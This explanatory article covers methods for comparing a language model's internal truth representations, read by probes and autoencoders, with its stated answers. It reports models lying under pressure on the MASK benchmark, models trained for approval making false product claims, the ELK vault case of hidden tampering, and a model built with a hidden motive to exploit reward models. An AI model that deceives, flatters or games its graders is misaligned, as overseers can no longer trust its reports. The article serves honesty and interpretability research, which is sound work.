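# Comparing a language model's internal truth representations with its stated answers

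## What is compared, and why

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, so anyone can ask it whether a claim is true and read the answer. Researchers with access to the model's inner workings can also extract a verdict from the numbers it computes while processing the claim. AI safety researchers compare the two verdicts mainly to check the model's honesty. If they differ, the model might contain information that its answers don't reveal, or it might have learned to give answers that people approve of. The tool for reading the numbers might also be wrong, and much of the work in this field goes into ruling that out.

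### Two places to look for a verdict

A language model first splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes how these lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's lists, and the model makes its prediction from the last layer's output. An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. The prediction is a probability for every token that could come next. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and running again.

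Asking a language model a question such as "Is Sting a police officer?" gives two things to compare. The first is the model's *stated answer*, which can be the text it writes or the probabilities behind that text. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, its stated answer is "yes", with a probability of 0.75 once the other words are excluded. The second is an *internal reading*, which a *probe* produces from the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, trained on claims with known answers to tell true from false.

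The Sting question comes from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023). The language model put high probability on "yes", which is wrong (Sting is a musician who sang with a band called The Police), while a probe on its activations favoured "no". A difference like this between the internal reading and the stated answer is a *divergence*. Liu and colleagues worked with GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by today's standards, and they argue that most of the divergences they found had more ordinary causes than deception.

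Later models' internal representations also diverge from their stated answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or who a person's spouse is. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and scored every answer in two ways, from the model's token probabilities and with a probe on its activations. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, one correct answer and one incorrect, in which the correct one scored higher. Measured knowledge was higher with the probe for all three models, by an average of 40 percent in relative terms, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 9 percent of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when the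 researchers added it to the list.

Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the probe was trained on around 2,000 labelled questions and the token probabilities were used without such training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same advantage in their own experiments. Even a smaller gap would matter, though. Nothing in those questions gave the models a reason to mislead, so a model can fail to state what its activations encode without lying.

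### Truth, belief and statement

We need separate names for what is true (for example, that Sting is not a police officer), what the model believes, and what it states.

Whether language models have beliefs in a full sense is disputed, but the comparison needs only a thinner notion. Here, a *belief* is what the model takes to be true, as shown by more than one kind of evidence. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. The model names Paris when asked for the capital, and it also sends a traveller to Paris when someone in the south of France asks for directions to the capital. A fact that the model uses wherever it is relevant looks more like a belief than one that appears in a single correct answer, which could be a fluke of phrasing.

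A *lie* is a false statement made by a model that believes it to be false. The Sting question has four possible outcomes, because the model's belief and its statement can each be right or wrong.

| The model believes | The model answers | Divergence? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| not an officer (right) | "no" (right) | no | an honest, accurate answer |
| not an officer (right) | "yes" (wrong) | yes | a lie |
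| an officer (wrong) | "yes" (wrong) | no | an honest mistake |
| an officer (wrong) | "no" (right) | yes | a true answer that goes against the belief |

The comparison detects cases where a model internally represents a claim correctly but answers incorrectly. It doesn't detect errors that appear in both the representation and the answer. For example, if a model has learned that Sting of The Police is a policeman, its internal representation and stated answer will agree, but both will be false. Agreement between the two is therefore no evidence that either is correct, and the comparison can't replace fact-checking.

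The table also assumes that the internal reading matches the model's belief. Researchers can't observe the belief directly, and a faulty probe can show a divergence between belief and stated answer that doesn't exist, or hide one that does.

The definition of a lie leaves out intent, which many definitions include. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term *strategic deception* for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Stating a known falsehood is a much broader category, which includes a model that has learned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and perhaps a model playing a villain in a story. Detecting strategic deception requires showing that a model is trying to achieve a goal by influencing what its audience believes, whereas detecting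 a known falsehood only requires showing that the model believes one thing and states another. Smith and colleagues doubt that the second is much easier, because it still requires establishing what the model believes.

### Why training does not choose between honesty and approval

Developers can't easily train a model to be honest and skip the checking, because training rewards some outputs over others, usually based on whether a person, or a model that imitates one, judged the answer to be good.

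A language model might learn to answer truthfully, or it might learn to answer as a human marker would. On questions the marker can answer correctly, both rules produce the same answers and receive the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. The answers differ only when the marker is mistaken or doesn't know. If the training set includes any such questions with wrong marks, imitating the marker receives more reward than telling the truth.

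The result may be *wrong generalization*, in which the model's behaviour matches the intended rule on training questions but follows another rule on new ones. Test scores would not reveal this if the test questions are ones that people can mark too.

Explicitly rewarding a model for pleasing people has a large effect on its claims. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had small Llama models advise shoppers in a simulated marketplace and controlled what each model knew about the feature the shopper wanted. When a model's information showed that the product lacked the feature, it still claimed the product had it in 11.8 percent of cases before training for user satisfaction and 67.9 percent after. When the information didn't cover the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

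Liang and colleagues also estimated belief, from the probabilities that the model put on the answers to a multiple-choice question. They concluded that the models had not become much more confused about the products and had mostly stopped reporting what they knew. Their "Bullshit Index" puts a number on this: it is one minus the absolute correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether the model asserts it. An honestly mistaken model scores near 0, because its claims follow its beliefs, and a model whose claims ignore its beliefs scores near 1. (A perfectly consistent liar also scores near 0, with the correlation reversed in sign.)

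This experiment is easier than the general problem, though. Training rewarded flattery, so it's not surprising that the models learned it. In the harder case, honesty and approval-seeking receive exactly the same reward during training, and the difference between them appears only afterwards, on questions that nobody graded.

### The guarded diamond and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known statement of that harder case. It is a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on making AI systems act as their developers intend. The report describes a hypothetical AI that runs a vault with a diamond inside. The vault has far too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well. The system's core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and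 outputs what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would like.

Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted footage would show nothing wrong, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form. That representation is the *latent knowledge* of the report's title, and Christiano and colleagues ask how to extract it.

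The obvious way is to add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can supply correct answers for cases people can't understand, so the developers train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens. They then rely on the reporter to answer well in the hard cases, which is called *easy-to-hard generalization*.

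To show how it could fail, the report supposes that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables in which each one's probability depends on its neighbours. The two webs need not contain the same variables. The predictor might track what occupies every point in space, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Two reporters then fit the training data:

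- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It checks which points the diamond occupies, finds that they lie in the robber's pack, and answers accordingly.
- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

In easy cases, people draw the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score in training. When a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is still there.

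Better training data helps only partly. If a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage with what really happened, a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer gets some answers wrong. But a reporter that simulates the most careful viewer, one who checks for every trick a human could devise, still does as well as the translator. If AI assistants also teach the operator new science, the labels can reflect facts that no unaided person knows. The reporter can then simulate a viewer with the same education, and the vault's AI may still exploit some regularity that it found in training and that human-style science would have needed more computing power to find. Christiano and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, such data isn't enough and training would also need some built-in preference for the translator. When ARC announced the report, it described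 the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

The qualifier "in the worst case" matters because the report's method is a game in which one player proposes a training strategy and the other wins by describing any coherent scenario where it fails, however unlikely. A win for the second player doesn't show that real training tends to produce human simulators. The report even finds it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would turn out to be a translator, since the predictor has already done the work of understanding the scene. The report doesn't try to answer the empirical question of how often each outcome happens in real models.

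A model most clearly "knows" that its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event did not occur. Those predictions are evidence of belief that doesn't depend on asking the model what it believes.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) turned the thought experiment into an experiment on language models. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, the Bob answer treated a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high. Probes trained only on Alice prompts still mostly gave the correct answer on Bob prompts, even where the model's own output was wrong. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful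 and truthful contexts, and 75 percent when it was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In this experiment, at least, the probes behaved more like a translator than a human simulator. But the researchers knew the answers to these questions, and a probe trained on human labels could itself turn out to be a human simulator on questions whose answers they didn't know.

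Mallen and colleagues also point out that an internal reading can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or the human labels, as long as it makes different mistakes.

### Honesty against accuracy, by questioning alone

The comparison concerns *honesty*, which is agreement between what a model states and what it believes. Honesty differs from *accuracy*, which is agreement between what the model believes and what is true. Researchers have often treated tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty. On such tests, a model that has learned more facts looks more honest even if it is no more likely to state what it believes.

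The benchmark MASK, from Ren and colleagues, separates the two without looking inside the model. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent), and a pressure prompt, which puts the model in a situation where a falsehood would be convenient. The model responds to the pressure prompt and separately answers neutral questions about the same fact. The neutral answers are taken as its belief.

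The page for Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard describes how the benchmark checks a model's belief. The tester asks the main question three times ("Can living woolly mammoths be found in the San Diego Zoo?") and, if the answers agree, asks two related questions once each. If any answers are inconsistent, MASK treats the model as having no belief on the point. A second language model then converts each response into a position on the proposition, and a program compares the positions. If the statement and belief differ, MASK records a lie, even if the statement is true.

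In early 2025, the rate of lying on MASK ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The scoring may explain some of that fall. MASK doesn't count a lie where a model has no consistent belief, and small models are inconsistent more often, though Ren and colleagues also compute a version that drops those examples. Evasion doesn't count as lying either, so a model can get a high honesty score by never committing to an answer.

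Those models are now outdated. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public test on 12 newer ones and found high honesty scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that intervening directly on activations raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6 to 81.2 percent honest answers. This is some evidence that a model's internal activations affect its honesty, and not only what it knows.

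It is unclear how far MASK's labels can be trusted. Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to lift the pressure to lie, and the model's own account of whether it had lied matched the label in 83.6 percent of cases. Smith and colleagues are less confident in the labels. In one MASK example, the model plays an agent who guards a secret facility and has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also included stage directions about its ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, which looks a lot like fiction writing. Examples of this type make up 27 percent of Scale Labs' private test set. They have no belief questions, and the benchmark assumes that the model believes what the prompt has told it.

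Prompts can also change a model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. A test that assumes Gemini believes what it usually says about its identity would score its claim to be Qwen as a lie, when the model may have accepted what it read.

The most fundamental limit of any method that works by questioning is that neutral questions reveal a belief only if the model answers them honestly, and a model that is keeping up a lie has good reason to continue it in the follow-up questions. The tester then has to infer what the model believes now from its behavior in another context where it had no motive to lie, and the Qwen case makes that inference doubtful. A probe doesn't need the second context because it reads the activations that the model computes while it is answering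 the pressure prompt.

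## Training a probe to read truth from activations

Researchers train a truth probe by running many claims through a language model, which they leave unchanged, and looking for a pattern in its activations that correlates with whether a claim is true. They can do this with claims that people have labeled true or false, or without labels.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched the activations, without using labels, for a feature that assigns opposite truth values to the "yes" and "no" answers to a question. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on statements labelled true or false. It estimated the probability that a statement was truthful from the activations the model computed while reading or writing it. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes the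 classifier as a small neural network trained on statements about various topics.

Critics soon found that both kinds of probe could fail on simple changes of wording, such as an added "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied only plain factual statements and found that *linear* probes, which compute a weighted sum of an activation's values, could separate true statements from false ones. The probe's weights define a *truth direction*. Moving an activation along this direction raises the probe's score, and moving it at right angles to the direction leaves the score unchanged.

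### Collecting the statements

The training claims should be about facts the model has almost certainly learned. If the model never learned a fact, its activations can't separate the true version from the false one, and the label adds only noise. Marks and Tegmark therefore filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y".

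True and false claims also shouldn't differ in some other way that a probe could detect instead, such as how likely the wording is. Language models learn from text in which "Paris is in France" is far more common than "Paris is in Japan". Across the city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. Adding "not" changed the correlation to −0.63, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but still ends in the expected word. Likelihood is much less useful to a probe trained on both sets, and Marks and Tegmark found that such probes did better on other topics.

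Another way to hold everything else fixed is to pair answers to the same question. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question comes with correct and incorrect answers, so the two groups match in topic and difficulty.

The false group has to contain wrong answers, not just missing ones. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of false group in *Correctness Is a Direction*, using Qwen-2.5-1.5B and four-option science questions. A direction from "no answer" to "correct answer" picked the correct option 35.1 percent of the time, worse than the 41.0 percent from the model's own token probabilities. A direction from wrong answers to correct ones picked it 61.1 percent of the time. The first direction had mostly captured whether an answer was present, not whether it was correct.

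### Choosing the token and the layer

A model with 40 layers produces 400 activations for a ten-token sentence, and most are of little use. Marks and Tegmark located the useful ones by running a model on two prompts. One prompt asked the model to label "The city of Toronto is in Canada" as true or false, and the other replaced Toronto with Chicago. They copied one activation at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

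Activations in three places affected the model's answer: over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and just before the answer. The first group probably encodes which city it is, and the last encodes the model's prediction. The middle group is the best candidate for a representation of whether the whole statement is true, so the probes were trained on it, using layer 15 at the full stop for LLaMA-2-13B. Activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, with every statement ending in "China" grouped together whether or not it was true.

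Averaging activations over all tokens can also work. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared this with using the last token and using every token separately, and chose the average, at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B.

The best layer for a probe is usually between the early layers and the last ones. Cho and colleagues found it between 46 and 75 percent of the way through all eight of their models with at least a billion parameters. In three small GPT-2 models, it was the final layer. Armstrong and colleagues report 56 to 70 percent for five models. They attribute this to early layers mostly handling wording and grammar, and to the last layers losing some of the representation's structure as they turn it into a prediction of the next token. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers to separate unambiguous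 true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy.

Trying 30 layers and reporting only the best one overstates the probe's accuracy, since some layer will do well by luck. The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of questions and report accuracy on another. Cho and colleagues found that their choice of settings biased their results by less than 0.03 in AUROC for the two models they report.

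### The difference of means

With labelled activations in hand, the simplest classifier needs only two averages. Let m_true be the average activation of the true statements and m_false the average of the false ones. The truth direction d is the difference between them:

d = m_true − m_false

The score of a new activation x is the dot product d · x, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A natural threshold t is halfway between the scores of the two averages:

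t = ½ (d · m_true + d · m_false)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two per activation are enough to show how the method works. Suppose three true statements have activations (2, 1), (3, 0) and (4, 2), and three false ones have (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 2).

1. The average of the true activations is (3, 1), and the average of the false ones is (0, 1).
2. The direction is (3, 1) − (0, 1) = (3, 0). The second number drops out, because it has the same average in both groups.
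3. The two averages score 9 and 0, so the threshold is 4.5. The true statements score 6, 9 and 12, and the false ones score 0, 3 and −3, so all six land on the correct side.
4. A new statement with activation (2.5, 4) scores 3 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 7.5. That is above 4.5, so the probe reads it as true.

In step 4, the new statement's second number is higher than any in the training data, but the probe ignores it.

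*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) applies the same classifier, with the same midpoint, to medical questions. Fitting this classifier requires only computing the two averages, so its success is evidence that the truth signal is a simple geometric property of the activations and not something a flexible classifier constructed.

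### Logistic regression

The other standard choice is logistic regression, which learns its weights w and a constant b by trial and correction. Its output is a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

During training, the loss is −log p for each true statement and −log(1 − p) for each false one. A true statement therefore adds about 0.11 to the total loss if p = 0.9 and about 2.30 if p = 0.1. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower this total. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used 70 percent of the statements for training, which ran for 1,000 steps, and the other 30 percent for testing. Researchers usually also add a penalty on large weights, because an activation often has more numbers than there are training statements. Many different directions can then separate the training set perfectly, but most of them will do poorly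 on new statements.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can disagree even when both classify every training statement correctly. In the example above, the two numbers in each activation add up to 1 for false statements and at least 3 for true ones. The direction (1, 1) leaves the widest gap between the groups, so logistic regression with no penalty approaches it, with a threshold of 2. Both probes classify (2.5, 4) as true. But the difference of means gives a statement at (0, 4) a score of 0, well below its threshold, and classifies it as false, while the logistic probe gives it a score of 4 and classifies it as true.

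Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. Suppose the model represents an unrelated feature, such as the subject of the sentence, along a direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression then learns a direction tilted away from truth, because the tilt cancels the feature's interference and improves accuracy on the training data. Subtracting the mean activation of false statements from that of true statements largely removes the unrelated feature, provided it is equally common in both groups.

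An intermediate version replaces d · x with d · Σ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the numbers in an activation vary together within each group. In the worked example, this turns the direction (3, 0) into a multiple of (4, 1). Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the new statements come from the same dataset as the training ones, because the interference may be different in other datasets. In the larger models, all of these probes had similar accuracy on new topics, but adding the plain difference of means to the activations usually changed the model's answers more than adding the other probes' directions did.

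### Setting the threshold and testing the probe

The midpoint is a starting choice for the threshold. Many researchers instead subtract the dataset's average activation and set the threshold at zero. This gives the same result as the midpoint when half of the statements are true, but otherwise it can change how the probe classifies a statement. If nine out of ten statements in the worked example were true, with the same two group averages, the average score would be 8.1 instead of 4.5, and the probe would classify the new statement, which scored 7.5, as false.

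The output of a probe also isn't a calibrated probability just because it lies between 0 and 1. Putting the worked example's margin of 3 (7.5 minus 4.5) through σ gives 0.95. Cho and colleagues use a different formula, based on how far an activation is from each average:

confidence = e^(−distance to m_true) / (e^(−distance to m_true) + e^(−distance to m_false))

It gives 0.70 for the same statement. The two formulas always classify a statement the same way, because an activation is on the true side of the midpoint exactly when it is closer to the average for true statements than to the average for false ones. Checking whether claims with a reading of 0.95 are true 95 percent of the time requires comparing the readings with known answers.

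In real data, the two groups overlap far more than in the example. When Armstrong and colleagues scored single answers to science questions, correct ones averaged 0.0255 and wrong ones −0.0084, with a standard deviation of about 0.048. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold midway between the two averages would classify only about 64 percent of each group correctly. The AUROC was 0.693.

The final test uses questions not used in training. At a minimum, the test set must exclude reworded training questions, so Cho and colleagues put all the answers to a given question in either the training set or the test set. A harder test changes the topic. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on Spanish vocabulary. The probes were more than 95 percent accurate in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B. However, some probes that do well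 on one dataset perform close to chance on another.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues designed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to work even when people can't supply correct labels. It relies on the fact that the answer to a clear-cut question can't be both "yes" and "no".

The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x+) and once with "No" (x−). Exactly one of the two is true, but the method doesn't need a label showing which. It runs both through the model and records the activations.

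The two activations differ in the final word as well as in truth, and the final word is the more conspicuous difference. To remove it, the researchers average all the "Yes" activations in the dataset and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" activations. A linear probe followed by σ then turns each adjusted activation into a probability that the text is true. Training chooses the weights that make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

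loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term penalizes inconsistency. The probabilities that "Yes" and "No" are right should add up to 1, so if one is 0.9, the other should be 0.1. The term grows as their sum moves away from 1. The second term penalizes low confidence. It is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
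|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | (0 − 1)² = 1 | 0² = 0 | 1 |

Both terms are necessary. A probe could get zero loss on the first term alone by outputting 0.5 for everything, and on the second alone by outputting 0 for both answers to every question. To get a single score from the trained probe, Burns and colleagues average its probability for "yes" with one minus its probability for "no". For the first row of the table, this gives ½ [0.9 + (1 − 0.2)] = 0.85.

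The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale is "true". Probabilities of 0.9 for a claim and 0.1 for its negation have the same loss as 0.1 and 0.9, so a probe with every answer reversed would do just as well in training. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the right orientation without labels, since "A and B" can't be true more often than A alone.

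Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate. The models' output probabilities, adjusted so that each answer came up half the time, were 67.2 percent accurate, and a logistic regression probe trained with labels was 83.7 percent accurate. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' outputs and the labelled probe.

In an experiment closer to the method's purpose, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage more wrong answers. This lowered the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. However, they note that a prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models. The prefix may have confused UnifiedQA simply by being unusual, in which case the experiment didn't test a model that represents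 the right answer internally but outputs a wrong one.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) points out that CCS scores also aren't probabilities in the full sense. The loss pushes the scores for the "Yes" and "No" versions of one claim towards a total of 1, but it doesn't link "Cats are mammals" to "Cats are not mammals", so a probe can give both a high score.

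### The first principal component

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no loss function. They made the same pairs and the same adjustment, then subtracted each "No" activation from the matching "Yes" activation. This difference should point from false to true when the correct answer is yes, and the opposite way when it is no, so the differences should vary widely along the truth direction. They therefore used the *first principal component*, the direction along which the differences vary most, as the probe, with a threshold of zero. It was 70.1 percent accurate, about a percentage point below CCS.

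Suppose the first number of an activation represents truth, and four questions give the differences (3, 1), (2, −1), (−3, 1) and (−2, −1). The first number varies more than the second, so the principal component is (1, 0), and the probe gives the first two questions one answer and the last two the other.

Now suppose the second number records whether an answer agrees with an opinion expressed in the prompt, and the model represents this more strongly than truth. The differences become (3, 4), (2, −4), (−3, 4) and (−2, −4). The principal component is now (0, 1), so the probe sorts the same questions by agreement. The activations still contain the same information about truth, but the probe doesn't use it.

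### What each source of labels builds in

A probe trained on labelled claims learns whatever distinguishes the claims people marked true from the ones they marked false. On easy questions, that could be truth or what most people believe. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable" using their simple, uncontroversial statements. Adding more labels of the same kind won't help, just as adding more easy cases couldn't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

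Label-free training avoids copying people's mistakes, but it depends on truth being the most prominent feature left after subtracting the averages. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) objects that in CCS this subtraction removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. The consistency requirement doesn't guarantee that the probe finds truth, since any feature that splits the pairs cleanly can satisfy it.

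Researchers often use some labels even with label-free methods, to orient the probe or choose a layer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), for example, uses the layer where CCS performed best on a set of school mathematics problems, and finding that layer requires the answers. The paper also compares each method with a random direction and a fully labelled probe, which serve as a floor and a ceiling for performance.

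Labels are the better choice for questions that people can answer reliably. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.85 for CCS, which trains without labels, and 0.80 to 0.94 for labelled probes on the same four models. The argument for label-free training concerns questions that people can't answer, where the two methods can't be compared this way because there are no reliable labels to score them against.

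### How simple a probe can be

Probes simpler than Azaria and Mitchell's neural network turned out to be enough. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), small neural networks were less accurate than logistic regression, and the difference of means gave reasonable accuracy. Cho and colleagues tested this more thoroughly on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They first reduced each activation to between two and eight dimensions, using the labels to help choose them. Assigning each reduced activation to the closer of the true and false averages then came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained linear probe. More complex classifiers did no better, and using two or three averages per group instead of one gave slightly worse results. The activations for true and false answers seem to form two similar clusters, one shifted relative to the other.

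The reduction helps but isn't essential. The difference of means already had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 on the original activations, and the reduction added about 0.06.

A direction computed from two averages also needs few labels. For the smallest GPT-2 model, Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labelled examples, 90 percent of the value with the full data. Guessing already gives 0.5, however, so 25 labels provide only roughly 70 percent of the full data's improvement over guessing. Armstrong and colleagues used 50 labelled questions, each with one correct and several wrong answers, and their mean direction came within 2.1 percentage points of a logistic probe trained on the same examples. Doubling the number of questions didn't improve accuracy. But they used more labelled questions to choose the layer, so the full procedure needed more than 50.

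All of these results depend on the format of the text. Cho and colleagues gave their models prewritten answers to read, and leave open whether the same directions work on answers a model writes itself. Armstrong and colleagues tried this with trivia questions. The model wrote five answers to each question, and the direction trained on short science answers picked one. Its picks were correct 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the model's default answers. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was among the five would have scored 46.7 percent. They attribute the result to the mismatch in format, since the last token of a long sentence isn't comparable to the last token of a one-word answer. They suggest training on answers in the same form as those the probe will judge, but haven't yet tested this.

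## Reading features and putting activations into words

A truth probe measures only the distinction it was trained on. When a model states a falsehood, the probe may show that the activations look like those of a false claim. It can't show which answer the model computed instead, or whether the model also represented the user's opinion or the possibility that it was being tested. Sparse autoencoders give more detail by splitting an activation into parts that people can label, and several newer tools do so by translating activations into words.

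### Sparse autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a dictionary of directions, called *features*. For each activation, it computes how strongly each feature is present, and most of these strengths should be zero. In a simple version, training minimizes this loss:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), where x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, the d's are directions of length 1, and the f's are their nonnegative strengths. The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes using features.

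Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The first two directions rebuild it exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The third also rebuilds it exactly, with a strength of only 5, so the penalty favours using that one feature. Researchers hope that a direction that is repeatedly useful in this way corresponds to a single concept. In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team reported on its Transformer Circuits Thread that a sparse autoencoder had extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

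Training uses no labels, so someone has to work out what each feature represents. Researchers, or a language model working for them, read the texts on which a feature is strongest and look for what they have in common. The resulting description is a guess, which researchers can test by checking whether the feature is active on new texts that fit the description and inactive on others, and by changing the feature's strength to see whether the model's output changes as expected.

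Features can show where an answer came from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while Opus was reading the problem, and one for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. The researchers estimated that "ends in 91" contributed more to the final answer. A truth probe might have marked 491 as correct, but it couldn't have shown where the answer came from.

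However, the dictionary can lack a feature for a concept the model has, so a missing feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. The same researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on generic text and applied it to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known errors in the models that score answers during training. They found a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the things those scoring models supposedly rewarded, but none for the scoring errors in general.

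### How a Natural Language Autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced *Natural Language Autoencoders* (NLAs) in May 2026. An NLA also learns by rebuilding activations, but it passes them through English text instead of a list of feature strengths. It needs two extra copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers run text through the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activation at one token and one layer.
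2. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and outputs an activation.
4. The squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one is the error. The verbalizer gets more reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error, and the reconstructor adjusts its weights to make the error smaller still.

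An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a middle layer as input. The researchers therefore had another Claude model read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these guesses before step 4. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text.

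The score for rebuilding is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstruction score of 0 is equivalent to always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

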